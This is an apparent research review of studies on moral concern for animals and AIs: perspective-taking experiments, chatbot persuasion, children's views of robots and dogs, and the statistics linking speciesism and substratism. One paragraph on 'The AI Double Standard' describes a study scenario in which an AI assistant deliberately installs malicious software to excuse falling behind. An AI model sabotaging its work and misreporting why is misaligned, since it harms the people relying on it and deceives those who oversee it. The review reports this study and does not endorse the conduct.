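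In one experiment, 271 Americans read about a farmed pig that lived in a crowded indoor space until it was slaughtered. In the other, 273 Americans read about an emulation (an AI made by scanning a human brain) that worked in a factory under unpleasant conditions until it became obsolete and was shut down. The researchers randomly divided each sample into three groups of about 90. They asked one group to imagine how the pig or emulation felt, asked another to "remain objective and detached", and gave the third no instructions.

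Most earlier experiments compared people told to take another's perspective with people told to be objective, and had no group without instructions. A difference between the two groups could mean that perspective taking increases empathy or that trying to be objective suppresses it. A meta-analysis of experiments about humans found mostly the latter. Ladak and colleagues expected perspective taking to increase empathy more for pigs and emulations, because people feel less empathy for them to begin with.

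The table shows average scores on scales from 1 to 7. Empathic concern combines six feelings, such as compassion and tenderness. Self-other overlap is how close participants felt to the pig or emulation, measured by their choice among pictures of increasingly overlapping circles.

| Measure | Perspective taking | No instructions | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pig experiment** | | | |
| Moral concern for farmed pigs | 5.12 | 4.72 | 4.93 |
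| Moral concern for all farmed animals | 5.13 | 4.89 | 5.00 |
| Speciesism | 2.98 | 3.27 | 2.86 |
| Empathic concern | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.03 |
| Self-other overlap | 3.86 | 3.35 | 2.93 |
| **Emulation experiment** | | | |
| Moral concern for emulations | 3.95 | 4.05 | 4.04 |
| Substratism | 3.96 | 4.14 | 4.16 |
| Empathic concern | 4.16 | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Self-other overlap | 3.13 | 3.05 | 2.62 |

The instructions did not significantly change moral concern, speciesism or substratism. For pigs, the experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate benefit. People who took the pig's perspective showed 0.40 points more moral concern than people without instructions, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.85. The result for emulations is stronger evidence of little or no benefit, because the difference was −0.10 points and the top of its confidence interval (0.44) is about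 a quarter of a standard deviation.

Perspective taking also changed participants' feelings less in the emulation experiment. Compared with no instructions, it raised self-other overlap by 0.51 points for the pig but only 0.08 for the emulation. Ladak and colleagues suggest that an emulation may be so unlike anything people know that they cannot easily imagine being one. Participants also found the emulation's story less believable, rating it 2.51 out of 5, compared with 4.32 for the pig's. Some may have seen no point in imagining the feelings of something they thought could never exist.

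### Why feelings changed but moral attitudes did not

Participants who took the emulation's perspective felt more empathic concern and more overlap with it than participants who tried to be objective, but average moral concern was almost the same in both groups. Participants who felt more empathic concern and overlap also tended to show more moral concern.

Ladak and colleagues examined this with a mediation analysis, which divides the total effect of the instructions into indirect effects, which pass through the measured feelings, and a direct effect, which is everything else. Each indirect effect is the product of two numbers: how much the instructions change a feeling, and how strongly that feeling predicts moral concern when the instructions and the other feeling stay the same. For moral concern for emulations, the standardized effects of perspective taking compared with objectivity were

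0.07 (empathic concern) + 0.05 (overlap) − 0.14 (direct) = −0.02

The published total is −0.03 because of rounding. The direct effect and both indirect effects were significant, but they cancelled out. Ladak and colleagues found similarly opposing effects for concern for farmed animals and for speciesism.

They suggest that perspective taking helps by increasing empathy, while trying to be objective helps in some other way. For example, people who try to be objective may reason more carefully about beings they have rarely considered, and conclude that a being's species or what it is made of is irrelevant. If so, unreflective bias might be a shared cause of low concern for animals and for AIs, and careful thought might increase concern for both.

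In *Liking but devaluing animals*, Caviola and Capraro (2020) found that people prioritised humans over animals less when asked to think emotionally than when asked to deliberate. Emotional thinking also increased their preference for dogs over other animals, so people treated different animals more equally when they deliberated. Deliberation may therefore reduce favouritism among animals without reducing the preference for humans.

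The apparent benefit of objectivity could also be a statistical artefact. Suppose the instructions change people's empathy but not their moral concern, and naturally warm-hearted people have more of both. Of two people who feel equally empathic, the one told to be objective is probably warmer by nature, because they felt that much empathy despite instructions that discouraged it. They would therefore tend to show more moral concern. The analysis would show a benefit of objectivity and an opposite indirect effect through empathy, although neither existed.

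Ladak and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the feelings and moral attitudes is only correlational. When they added personal distress to their models, the indirect effects of empathic concern on speciesism and substratism were no longer significant. To test whether empathy raises moral concern, researchers would need to change empathy in several ways and see whether moral concern changed with it each time.

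The similar results for pigs and emulations are therefore limited evidence of a shared cause. Even if empathy raises concern for both, it also raises concern for humans, so this would not show a special connection between animals and AIs. The indirect effects for pigs shrank by about a third after the researchers controlled for concern for other groups, including dogs, people and trees, which suggests that part of the effect was a general rise in concern. A similar adjustment made almost no difference for emulations.

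In the emulation experiment, those other groups included farmed pigs. Researchers could use the published data to test whether people who took the emulation's perspective became more concerned about pigs. They could also use the answers of the group that received no instructions to test whether concern for pigs correlates with concern for emulations.

### A chatbot argues for chimpanzees and digital humans

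In 2024 Carter Allen and Caviola reported an experiment on whether a chatbot could persuade people to care more about chimpanzees or digital humans. They recruited 400 Americans, representative of the country in age, gender and politics, and told them that chimpanzees and digital humans could suffer and feel pleasure as much as typical humans. They described the digital humans as copying every mechanism of a human body and brain.

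Participants rated both beings' intelligence and capacity to suffer, and how bad it would be to harm them, on scales where 100 meant the same as for a typical human. Each participant then had a four-round conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue that harming one of the two beings was as bad as harming a typical human. Afterwards, participants saw their original ratings and could change them. The table shows the average ratings of the being that participants had discussed.

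| Rating | Chimpanzees, before | Chimpanzees, after | Digital humans, before | Digital humans, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How bad it is to harm them | 83.9 | 87.6 | 44.4 | 56.9 |
| Capacity to suffer | 87.3 | 90.0 | 53.7 | 63.7 |
| Intelligence | 57.2 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 80.3 |

Before the conversation, participants thought digital humans were more intelligent than chimpanzees but much less able to suffer, even though they had just read that both could suffer as much as humans. Participants also disagreed much more about digital humans' capacity to suffer (standard deviation of 36.5 points) than about chimpanzees' (17.3).

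The conversation raised the harm rating by 12.5 points for digital humans and 3.7 for chimpanzees. The rating for chimpanzees had much less room to rise, so this difference doesn't show that attitudes to digital humans are easier to change. The chimpanzee rating started 16.1 points below the top of the scale and rose by 23 percent of that distance, while the rating for digital humans started 55.6 points below the top and rose by 22 percent of the distance. Allen and Caviola mention this ceiling effect, along with the possibility that people had thought less about digital humans.

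Participants could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find, because they had just heard one side of an argument and were then shown their old answers and invited to change them if their views had changed. Allen and Caviola acknowledge that such demand effects probably explain some or much of the result. They tried to allow for them by checking, for example, whether ratings of digital humans changed more among people who had discussed digital humans than among people who had discussed chimpanzees. This comparison accounts for any tendency to raise all ratings the second time, but people who wanted to please the researchers would mainly raise the rating of the being they had just discussed, which it can't account for.

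Stronger designs add a neutral conversation as a control, or wait before measuring again. *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion* reports an experiment in which 1,949 Americans divided a dollar between their favourite charity and a highly effective one. A dialogue with an AI raised donations to the effective charity by 45.9 percent compared with a control conversation, even though agreeing with the AI meant giving less to their favourite.

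*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether persuasion lasts. In the study, 53 people in Hong Kong rated misconduct by humans, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, and discussed it with chatbots. When a chatbot argued that an act was worse than participants had thought, their average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 9 and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and was 7.0 two weeks later. Ratings did not change significantly after neutral conversations.

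However, the chatbot argued for higher ratings when people had given low ones and for lower ratings when they had given high ones. Extreme answers tend to become more moderate when people answer again, even without persuasion, and in the neutral condition these rises and falls could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as an explanation for their results. Their study makes lasting persuasion about digital humans more plausible, but people who change their minds about nepotism may not change them about beings they have never met.

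### Doubt about suffering or bias against digital minds?

Allen and Caviola conclude that people give digital humans little moral weight mainly because they doubt that digital humans can suffer, and less because of substratism. In their regression, ten extra points of perceived suffering went with 6.5 extra points on the harm rating, compared with 1.2 for ten extra points of intelligence. Participants' messages to the chatbot were also mostly about the capacity to suffer.

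These coefficients allow a rough check on the conclusion. Before the conversation, the harm rating was 39.5 points higher for chimpanzees than for digital humans. The differences in perceived suffering and intelligence predict a gap of

(87.3 − 53.7) × 0.65 + (57.2 − 76.6) × 0.12 ≈ 19.5 points

which is about half the real one. The other half could include substratism.

But this calculation probably understates the importance of doubt about suffering. People answer questions about suffering imprecisely, and measurement error of this kind usually makes a regression coefficient too small. If people gave each being moral weight in exact proportion to how much they think it can suffer, the difference in perceived suffering would predict a gap of 33.6 points, about 85 percent of the actual gap. Doubt about suffering therefore seems to account for at least half of the gap and perhaps most of it.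 This assumes that doubt lowers concern, and that people don't deny suffering because they already dislike the idea of caring about a computer program.

The researchers also estimated that changed beliefs about suffering accounted for 5.92 points of the change in harm ratings for chimpanzees and 0.60 points for digital humans. These figures are puzzling because the rating for chimpanzees rose by only 3.7 points in total. The labels may have been swapped, in which case changed beliefs about suffering would explain about half of the rise for digital humans.

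Allen and Caviola find this encouraging because a factual doubt may be easier to change than a bias. But after a conversation with four rounds of argument for a being said to have exactly the same feelings as a human, participants still rated its capacity to suffer at only 63.7 on average.

It may also be possible to change how people treat AIs without changing their beliefs about suffering. *Moral Concern for AI* reports that participants in the experiment that paid people to "harm" ChatGPT became less willing to do so in later rounds. The chatbot thanked people when they spared it, so repeated contact with a responsive machine may restrain people whom an argument about consciousness would not convince.

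### Did persuasion about one being affect the other?

Allen and Caviola's experiment could have tested whether concern spreads between animals and AIs, because every participant rated both beings before and after the conversation. But the ratings of the being that participants had not discussed served only as a baseline for the statistical tests and do not appear in the published results.

The significant results do show that any spread was incomplete. If arguing for chimpanzees had raised concern for digital humans as much as arguing for digital humans did, the comparison between the two groups would have shown no effect. But a smaller spread remains possible. If arguing for chimpanzees raised the harm rating of digital humans by 4 points, for example, the researchers would have subtracted those 4 points from the 12.5-point rise and tested the remaining 8.5, which could still be highly significant.

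The researchers have published their data, so others could check for such a spread. A positive result would still need to be compared with results from people who had a neutral conversation, because people may raise all their ratings when they answer a second time. A null result would also be hard to interpret. Participants saw their earlier answers and were told to keep them if their views had not changed, so someone who had talked only about chimpanzees may not have reconsidered digital humans.

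Arguments for caring about animals could raise or lower concern for AI. The argument that chimpanzees can suffer relies partly on their similarity to humans as living creatures, so it might make digital humans seem less deserving. An argument that suffering matters regardless of what a being is made of should raise concern for both animals and digital humans. Researchers could compare the two arguments in conversations about pigs that never mention machines, then ask about digital humans a few weeks later in a seemingly unrelated survey. If only the second argument raised concern for digital humans, the effect would depend on the principle people had accepted, not just on caring more about pigs.

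### Moral spillover from animals to AI

Psychologists use the term "moral spillover" for the transfer of moral attitudes or behaviour from one setting to another. Manoli and Pauketat's *Moral Spillover in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) distinguishes transfer between behaviours, between contexts and over time. For example, someone who starts saving water may also start saving electricity, someone who cares about a real dog may extend that care to a robot dog, and someone who donates to a charity today may donate more often next year. The paper's main historical example is the 1800s anti-slavery movement, some of whose members became early campaigners for animals.

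Manoli and Pauketat's main evidence that moral concern transfers from animals to AIs is a study in which children with dogs at home treated a robot dog better than other children did. Even if having a dog caused the difference, people who care about a robot dog may not care about a program without a body. Manoli and Pauketat point out that a sentient algorithm might not benefit from this spillover because it doesn't look like any being people already care about.

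Most experiments on spillover to AIs test whether attitudes toward one AI spread to others. People who interact with a friendly robot, or imagine doing so, often become more positive about robots in general. Manoli and Pauketat found no evidence that these treatments produce lasting moral consideration for AIs. The experiments were mostly small and often about user experience. People may also express good intentions toward AIs without acting on them, as happens with the environment.

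Negative attitudes toward one AI can also spread to other AIs. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had 720 people read about a human or chatbot assistant at work. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. People who read this version thought the assistant and others of the same kind deserved less moral concern. In a second experiment with 684 people, the researchers gave the assistant a name and asked about all AIs or all humans. One AI's sabotage lowered moral concern for AIs in general, but one human's sabotage did not lower it for humans in general.

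The researchers suggest that people see AIs as more similar to one another than humans are. If so, concern for AIs may depend heavily on the latest story about a single AI, regardless of people's attitudes to animals. Positive information about one AI can also affect attitudes to others. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* found that describing a single AI as sentient raised moral consideration for AIs in general.

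Research on spillover from animals to humans bears more closely on whether concern for animals can spread to AIs, but its results conflict. In *When Closing the Human–Animal Divide Expands Moral Concern*, Bastian, Costello and colleagues (2012) had 51 students read an article that compared either animals to humans or humans to animals. The students then circled, from a list of animals, those they felt obliged to show concern for. Those who had read that animals are like humans circled an average of 15.0 animals, against 10.1 for the others, and rated a cow or sheep as more capable of sensation. In another experiment, the direction of the comparison also affected moral concern for marginalised human groups.

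The evidence about animals is fragile. Every group read an article, so the difference may have arisen because likening humans to animals lowered concern, not because likening animals to humans raised it. The researchers also excluded two people from the lower-scoring group because they had circled more than 23 animals. If we include them and assume they circled 24 each, the difference falls from 4.9 to about 3.8 animals and is no longer significant. On whether the effect extends to humans, Zhou, Bowie and colleagues (2024) found in *Humanizing animals does not reduce blatant dehumanization by children or adults* that presenting animals as more human-like did not make people less likely to openly liken other humans to animals.

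Learning about other nonhumans can affect attitudes to AI, at least on legal rights. In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked 1,270 Americans whether AIs or robots should have 11 rights, such as owning assets and being free from cruel treatment. Each participant then read one of four sets of cards and answered again.

| What the cards explained | Rise in support (standard deviations) |
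|---|---|
| Some nonhumans, such as a river in New Zealand, already have legal rights | 0.44 |
| An entity does not have to be human to have legal rights | 0.28 |
| Scholars disagree about the requirements for legal rights | 0.14 |
| Women, enslaved people and children have had fewer rights than other humans | 0.13 |

Every participant read some cards, so part of each rise in support may come from answering twice or from guessing the purpose of the study. Lima and colleagues argue that guessing had little influence because support rose consistently across the rights. But we would also expect a consistent rise if participants guessed that the researchers wanted more support. Comparing the sets of cards is more informative, because examples of nonhumans with rights raised support much more than reminders of humans excluded from rights.

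If people excluded AIs for the same reasons they have excluded other humans, we might expect the reminders to work better. The weak result fits the finding that substratism has little to do with prejudice against human groups. But the cards about nonhumans may have corrected a mistake about the law rather than widened anyone's moral circle. They raised support most for the rights to sign contracts, sue and own assets, which corporations already have. These rights don't depend on being able to suffer, and a person could support them for AIs without feeling moral concern for AIs or corporations.

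## Children's judgments of animals and robots

Young children show more moral concern than adults for both animals and robots, but they seem to lose each at different ages and for different reasons. Between the ages of 5 and 10, children increasingly deny that robots can feel, and they object less to robots being mistreated. Their preference for humans over animals changes little during those years and grows stronger later, although children and adults largely agree about how much animals can feel.

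If children excluded animals and robots from moral concern because they had learned that humans matter most, we would expect concern for the two to fall together. It could fall at different times if children excluded robots because they had learned how machines work, and animals because they had learned where meat comes from.

### Robots lose their feelings, then their protection

*Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* (Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, 2025) reports three studies with 415 children in the United States and Canada, and one with 156 American adults. In the first study, 116 children aged 4 to 13 heard stories in which a boy pushed Drew to the ground or called Drew a mean name. Each child was told that Drew was either another boy, a humanoid robot or a toy bear. The children rated how much this hurt Drew and how much Drew could think and feel, from 0 (not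 at all) to 3 (a lot). The adults answered the same questions.

| Average rating | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, children | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 |
| Agency, adults | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Experience, children | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Experience, adults | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Harm suffered, children | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Harm suffered, adults | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Children and adults disagreed most about the robot's feelings. Adults thought it could feel no more than the toy bear, while children placed it between the bear and the boy. Children also wanted nearly as much punishment for hurting the robot (2.43) as for hurting the boy (2.58). Adults wanted somewhat less punishment for hurting the robot than for hurting the boy. But they wanted more for hurting the robot than for hurting the bear, even though they thought the two suffered equally little. The adults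 may have been thinking of the robot's price or its owner.

In the second study, 148 children aged 5 to 10 each judged all three versions of Drew and said whether the mistreatment was okay. With each year of age, the gap between the boy and the robot widened by 0.34 points for experience, 0.22 for agency and 0.10 for how wrong the mistreatment was. An extra point of perceived experience went with 0.24 more points of wrongness, and an extra point of agency with 0.13. The yearly changes in perceived mind therefore predict a yearly change in moral judgment of

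0.34 × 0.24 + 0.22 × 0.13 ≈ 0.11

which is about as large as the real one. This is only a rough match, because the coefficients partly reflect differences between the boy, the robot and the bear. Children might also stop caring about robots first and then conclude that robots cannot feel.

In the third study, children had to give up more to show concern. For each of four recipients (a boy, a robot, a toy bear and a rock), 151 children aged 5 to 10 received four tokens, which they could give away or keep and exchange for a prize. Relative to what they gave the boy, children's giving to the robot fell by 0.12 tokens with each year of age. The same calculation, with coefficients from this study, predicts a fall of only 0.05 tokens, so the change in perceived mind accounts for less than half of the change in giving.

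Some of the younger children may have been playing along, since they attributed a surprising amount of mental life to the bear and the rock, and some gave the rock tokens. Reinecke and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and also that children may have been more generous because an experimenter was watching. But perceived experience fell faster with age for the robot than for the bear or the rock. If children had played along equally with all three and then grown out of it, we would expect similar declines. The rock probably started lower, however, so its ratings had less room to fall.

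### Saving a dog or a person

The main evidence on animals comes from *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (Wilks and Caviola, 2021). Wilks and Caviola asked 207 children aged 5 to 9 and 222 American adults to imagine that two boats were sinking and they could save only one. The boats carried different numbers of people, dogs or pigs, and participants could also say they couldn't decide. The table shows their choices when each boat carried one individual.

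| Choice | Save the human | Can't decide | Save the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or dog, children | 35% | 37% | 28% |
| Human or dog, adults | 85% | 7% | 8% |
| Human or pig, children | 57% | 25% | 18% |
| Human or pig, adults | 93% | 4% | 3% |

When one boat carried a human and the other 100 dogs, 71 percent of children chose to save the dogs, while 61 percent of adults chose to save the human.

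The researchers combined each person's choices into a score. Saving one human instead of *x* animals earned log₂(2*x*) points, which is 1 point for one animal and about 7.6 for 100. Scores ran from −14.96 (always saving the animals) to 14.96 (always saving the human). Children averaged 0.24 for dogs and 4.58 for pigs, while adults averaged 9.89 and 12.3. In a second study, 61 children and 64 adults said what "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would do. The results were similar, so the children were not just reporting that they liked dogs. Paruzel-Czachura (2024) found the same difference between children and adults in Poland.

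Older children did not favour humans significantly more than younger ones did. The correlation between age and preference for humans was .12 when the comparison was with dogs and .04 when it was with pigs. Wilks and Caviola conclude that the strong adult preference appears late, but the result for dogs is also consistent with a slow, steady rise. It amounts to about 0.6 points a year, and at that rate children would reach the adult average in their mid-twenties. The rise for pigs is about 0.2 points a year, too slow to reach the adult average unless it steepens at a later age.

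Studies of older children suggest when speciesism might develop. McGuire (2022), in *The development of speciesism*, compared children aged 9 to 11 with adults aged 18 to 21 and 29 to 59 (479 participants in total). The children were less speciesist than both adult groups and thought that farm animals should be treated better. But *How Should We Treat Farmed Animals?* (2025) found that 89 adolescents (average age 13.5) were more speciesist than 113 adults. The adolescents also set a lower standard for how people ought to treat farmed animals, although they rated eating meat as no more justified than the adults did.

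Speciesism may therefore rise steeply in early adolescence and then partly recede. Faunalytics' *Adolescents Are More Speciesist Than Adults* reports the researchers' explanation that, as teenagers learn more about how farms produce meat, they ease the conflict with their concern for animals by deciding that animals matter less. If so, the motive that leads adult meat-eaters to play down the minds of cows would first arise in adolescence.

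The evidence for such a peak is weak. The 89 adolescents were aged 10 to 17, so some were the same age as McGuire's children, and the sample is too small to show how speciesism changes across those eight years. None of these studies followed the same children as they grew up, so the teenagers may differ from the 44-year-olds because they belong to another generation, and they may not become less speciesist with age.

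### Do the two kinds of concern decline at the same ages?

Concern for robots seems to start falling earlier than concern for animals. The decline is clear between ages 5 and 10, when choices between humans and animals barely change. It probably continues into adolescence. In a study cited by Reinecke and colleagues, 15-year-olds who had watched an experimenter mistreat a robot were less likely than 9- and 12-year-olds to see it as having a mind and moral standing. Concern for both animals and robots may therefore fall in early adolescence.

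However, the age pattern depends on the question asked, since a child might place dogs further from the centre of their moral circle and still refuse to let one drown. *Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which 5-year-olds typically placed more animals at the centre, while 10-year-olds placed more humans there and animals further out. On that measure, concern for animals shifts during the same years as concern for robots.

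In a Sentience Institute podcast interview, Wilks described a similar pattern for animals, robots and people who live far away, with younger children feeling obliged to help a wider range of beings. Wilks tentatively favoured the explanation that people learn from others to exclude these beings. Children favour their own group by about age four, even when the groups are arbitrary, so a bias that appears after age ten is less likely to be innate. Wilks also suggested that adults teach small children broad rules, such as helping others. Children could then apply one rule to puppies, robots and strangers and learn the exceptions separately, in which case early concern for animals and robots would have a common source but its later loss would not.

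### Mind attribution fits robots better than animals

Differences in beliefs about minds between children and adults cannot explain why adults favour humans over animals more. In the boat study, children's ratings of the intelligence of humans, dogs and pigs, and of their capacity to feel pain, sadness and fear, were similar to adults' ratings. Within each age group, people who saw a larger gap in intelligence between humans and animals favoured humans more, but children and adults saw about the same gap.

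*Becoming Speciesist* tested this by matching people and monkeys on mental capacities. The researchers told 152 children aged 6 to 10 and 155 adults, in the United States and Spain, about a magical snowfall that had made some people and monkeys very clever and others much less clever. All of them could feel pain and emotions equally. Participants then chose whom to save from a sinking boat. In the table, −1 means that everyone saved the person and 1 means that everyone saved the monkey.

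| Person or monkey | US children | US adults | Spanish children | Spanish adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both very clever | −0.14 | −0.62 | −0.18 | −0.60 |
| Both less clever | 0.03 | −0.58 | −0.22 | −0.56 |
| Clever person, even cleverer monkey | 0.41 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.09 |

Children favoured the person less than adults did in every row. Caviola and colleagues conclude that children give less weight to species itself. Children may instead be reluctant to rank anyone. American children showed no preference between a clever person and a less clever one, whereas American adults favoured the clever person. Reluctance to rank explains the last row less well, because children in both countries tended to save the monkey. In Spain, children and adults did not differ significantly when choosing between one person and five monkeys, which is harder to explain if adults are much more speciesist.

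Children's beliefs about robots' minds do change with age, and their moral judgments change with them, but the two are not always linked. *Influence of Animallike Affective Non-verbal Behavior on Children's Perceptions* reports that children attributed more mental ability to an animal-like robot when it showed animal-like emotional behaviour. Children were less accepting of cruelty towards the robot if they saw it as more social, but generally not if they attributed more mental ability to it. A child may therefore want to protect a robot as a playmate without having decided whether it can think.

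### Children who judged both

Most of these studies asked about either animals or robots, so comparing their results means comparing different children. If concern for animals and concern for robots change differently with age, the difference could come from the samples or the questions. Even if both declined in the same way, that would not show that the same children lose both kinds of concern.

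*Autonomous Movement Predicts Children's Moral Regard and Prosocial Behavior* (Chernyak and Gary, 2014) presented early work on whether children who live with animals treat robots differently, and Chernyak and Gary published a fuller study in 2016. Children aged 5 and 7 played with a robot dog, which the researchers described either as moving by itself or as remote-controlled. When children believed that it moved by itself, those with a dog at home were more likely to treat it kindly. This study is the source of the claim that concern for animals carries over to machines.

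Chernyak and Gary could not randomly assign dogs to families. Parents who choose to get a dog may be fonder of animals, or more inclined to teach gentleness, than those who don't. Some children have a dog because they were already attached to animals and begged for one. Any of these differences could make a child kinder to a robot dog even if living with a real one had no effect. Researchers could get closer to an experiment by comparing families who have just adopted a dog with families still on the waiting list.

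A similar result for animals has the same problem. In the first boat study, children with regular exposure to dogs tended to favour dogs over humans (−2.26), while the others favoured humans (2.40). The children with regular exposure to dogs also favoured humans over pigs less strongly than the others did (3.02, compared with 5.95), which might suggest that their concern extended beyond dogs, but this difference did not reappear in the smaller second study.

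A few researchers have asked the same children about both animals and robots. *What do children make of robot dogs?* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a study by Gail Melson and colleagues in which 72 children aged 7 to 15 spent 45 minutes with Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and 45 minutes with a live Australian Shepherd. The children saw the live dog as more real and prodded Aibo like an object, but they were no more likely to say it was okay to hit Aibo than to hit the live dog. In *Exploring the role of aliveness in children's responses* (Barber, Somogyi and colleagues, 2023), 115 children aged 14 months to 14 years played with a dog, an animal-like robot and a moving toy dog. Most preferred the dog and attributed more mental ability to it than to the robot, although they spent about as much time with each.

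In the most direct comparison of ages, a 2019 study, Kristyn Sommer and colleagues asked children aged 4 to 10 about living things, robots and inanimate objects. Older children were more accepting than younger ones of harm to an animal-like robot, but not of harm to a living thing. This supports the idea that children withdraw concern from machines first. However, concern for a humanoid robot did not fall with age either, contrary to what Reinecke and colleagues later found.

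These results are averages, so they do not show whether the children most protective of the dog were also the most protective of the robot. Melson's question about hitting may be a poor way to find out, since nearly every child may say that hitting either dog is wrong. The boat dilemmas divide children much more evenly. Researchers could give each child one set of these dilemmas with dogs and another with robots, and repeat both every few years until adulthood to see whether the children who stop saving dogs also stop saving robots.

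## What a correlation between the two attitudes can establish

Very different causes can produce the same correlation between speciesism and substratism, and attitudes that share a cause can be almost uncorrelated. Researchers therefore need to measure other things in the same people, especially their beliefs about the minds of animals and AIs.

### The same figure from different causes

Suppose that one underlying trait, such as a general preference for humans, influences both attitudes. Each attitude's loading is its correlation with the trait. If nothing else connects the attitudes, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. With invented loadings of .60 for speciesism and .50 for substratism, it is

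.60 × .50 = .30

People one standard deviation above average in speciesism are, on average, .60 standard deviations above average in the trait. Half of that difference carries over to substratism, so they are, on average, .30 standard deviations above average in substratism.

Inferring what produced a correlation of .30 is much harder, because loadings of .75 and .40 would also give that correlation, as would causes that involve no common trait. All the numbers in the next table are invented.

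| Cause | Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One trait raises both attitudes | .60 × .50 | .30 |
| Speciesism raises substratism | .30 | .30 |
| Substratism raises speciesism | .30 | .30 |
| Speciesism strengthens a belief that only humans can have rights, which raises substratism | .50 × .60 | .30 |
| One trait raises both attitudes, and speciesism also raises substratism slightly | .40 × .50 + .10 | .30 |

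These differences matter for efforts to change attitudes. A campaign that made people less speciesist without changing the common trait would also reduce substratism in the cases described in the second, fourth and fifth rows, but not in the other two.

Measuring more attitudes makes the idea of a single trait testable. Suppose racism and sexism also depend on the trait, with loadings of .70 and .80. Then speciesism and substratism correlate at .30, and racism and sexism at .56. Speciesism and racism correlate at .42, and substratism and sexism at .40. Multiplying the correlations within each of these two pairings gives the same result:

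.30 × .56 = .42 × .40 = .168

If a single common trait is all that connects the attitudes, the products are always equal, whatever the loadings. If the products clearly differed in real data, at least two of the attitudes would have some further connection.

### How a third trait can produce the link

Suppose, in another invented example, that speciesism and substratism correlate at .30 and that each correlates at .50 with political conservatism. The partial correlation, which controls for conservatism, is

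(.30 − .50 × .50) / √((1 − .50²) × (1 − .50²)) = .05 / .75 ≈ .07

Conservatism accounts for .25 of the original .30 correlation between speciesism and substratism, so among people with the same politics, knowing how speciesist someone is would hardly help to predict their substratism.

Whether a partial correlation is significant depends partly on the size of the sample. Jaeger cites a 2019 study by Jackson in which a link between speciesism and prejudice against human groups remained significant after controlling for social dominance orientation, whereas the link in Dhont and colleagues' surveys did not. These results need not conflict, because the partial correlation in Dhont and colleagues' surveys averaged .06, which would be significant only in a sample of at least about 1,070 people, and their largest sample had 573.

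A small partial correlation also doesn't show that the third trait causes both attitudes. If speciesism made people more conservative, and conservatism made them more substratist, the partial correlation would shrink in the same way.

Controlling for the wrong variable can even create a link. Suppose that the two attitudes are unrelated, but that each correlates at −.50 with support for a charity that defends all sentient beings. Controlling for that support gives

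(0 − .25) / .75 ≈ −.33

Among people who support the charity equally, those who are more speciesist tend to be less substratist, because something else must offset the effect of their low opinion of animals on their support. A survey of the charity's own members could produce a similar spurious negative correlation.

### Unreliable questionnaires do not explain the weak link

Random error in questionnaires makes correlations look smaller than they are. In the survey by Pauketat and Anthis, substratism correlated at only .16 with social dominance orientation. The two scales had reliabilities of .84 and .89, where 1 would mean no random error. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of their product:

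.16 / √(.84 × .89) ≈ .19

The corrected figure is still small. Random error would reduce a correlation of .43, the average between dominance and speciesism, to .16 only if both scales had reliabilities of about .37.

This correction assumes that people have stable opinions. Someone who has never thought about artificial beings might answer every statement consistently one day and quite differently a month later, after watching a film about robots. If the test-retest reliability of substratism scores were only .50 (an invented figure), the corrected correlation would be about .25. Researchers would then have reason to think dominance matters more to people's settled views of AI than the original correlation suggests.

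When researchers control for a third trait, error in measuring it makes the trait seem to explain less of the correlation than it does. Suppose conservatism alone connects the two attitudes and each correlates with it at .50, so they correlate with each other at .25. With a perfect measure of conservatism, the partial correlation between the attitudes would be zero. With a measure whose reliability is .70, each attitude would correlate with measured conservatism at only .42, and the partial correlation would be about .09. Researchers might mistake this remainder for a special connection between attitudes toward animals and attitudes toward AIs.

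### How a habit of agreeing creates a correlation

The correction for random error cannot remove acquiescence, because someone who tends to agree with statements does so consistently. Suppose again that acquiescence accounts for 20 percent of the variance in each set of scores, and that it has nothing to do with either attitude. If agreeing raises the score on both scales, the observed correlation is

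.80 × true correlation + .20

If agreeing raises the score on one scale and lowers it on the other, the .20 is subtracted instead.

| True correlation (invented) | Agreeing raises both scores | Agreeing raises one and lowers the other |
|---|---|---|
| −.40 | −.12 | −.52 |
| −.20 | .04 | −.36 |
| .00 | .20 | −.20 |
| .30 | .44 | .04 |

In the second row, people who are more speciesist are actually less substratist, but the questionnaires show a slight positive correlation. Such reversals happen in practice. *Acquiescence bias and criterion validity* reports 160 tests with agree-or-disagree measures of attitudes such as populism, racism and sexism. The habit of agreeing severely distorted some of the relationships between them and gave others the wrong sign.

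The tendency to agree with survey statements may also be more common in some groups than others. Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, found that it was more common among strongly ideological people, which exaggerated the correlation between conservatism and belief in conspiracies. In a survey about animals and AIs, conservatism could similarly seem to explain a link between the two attitudes that came from this tendency to agree.

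### Common and specific components of prejudice

The psychologists Nazar Akrami, Bo Ekehammar and Robin Bergh divide each prejudice into a common component, shared with other prejudices, and a component specific to its target.

This division allows a rough estimate of how much generalized prejudice could contribute to a link between speciesism and substratism. If the common component accounts for 55 percent of the variance in ethnic prejudice, in line with the factor analyses of human prejudices, ethnic prejudice has a loading of √.55, or about .74. Speciesism correlates with ethnic prejudice at .24 on average, so its loading is

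.24 / .74 ≈ .32

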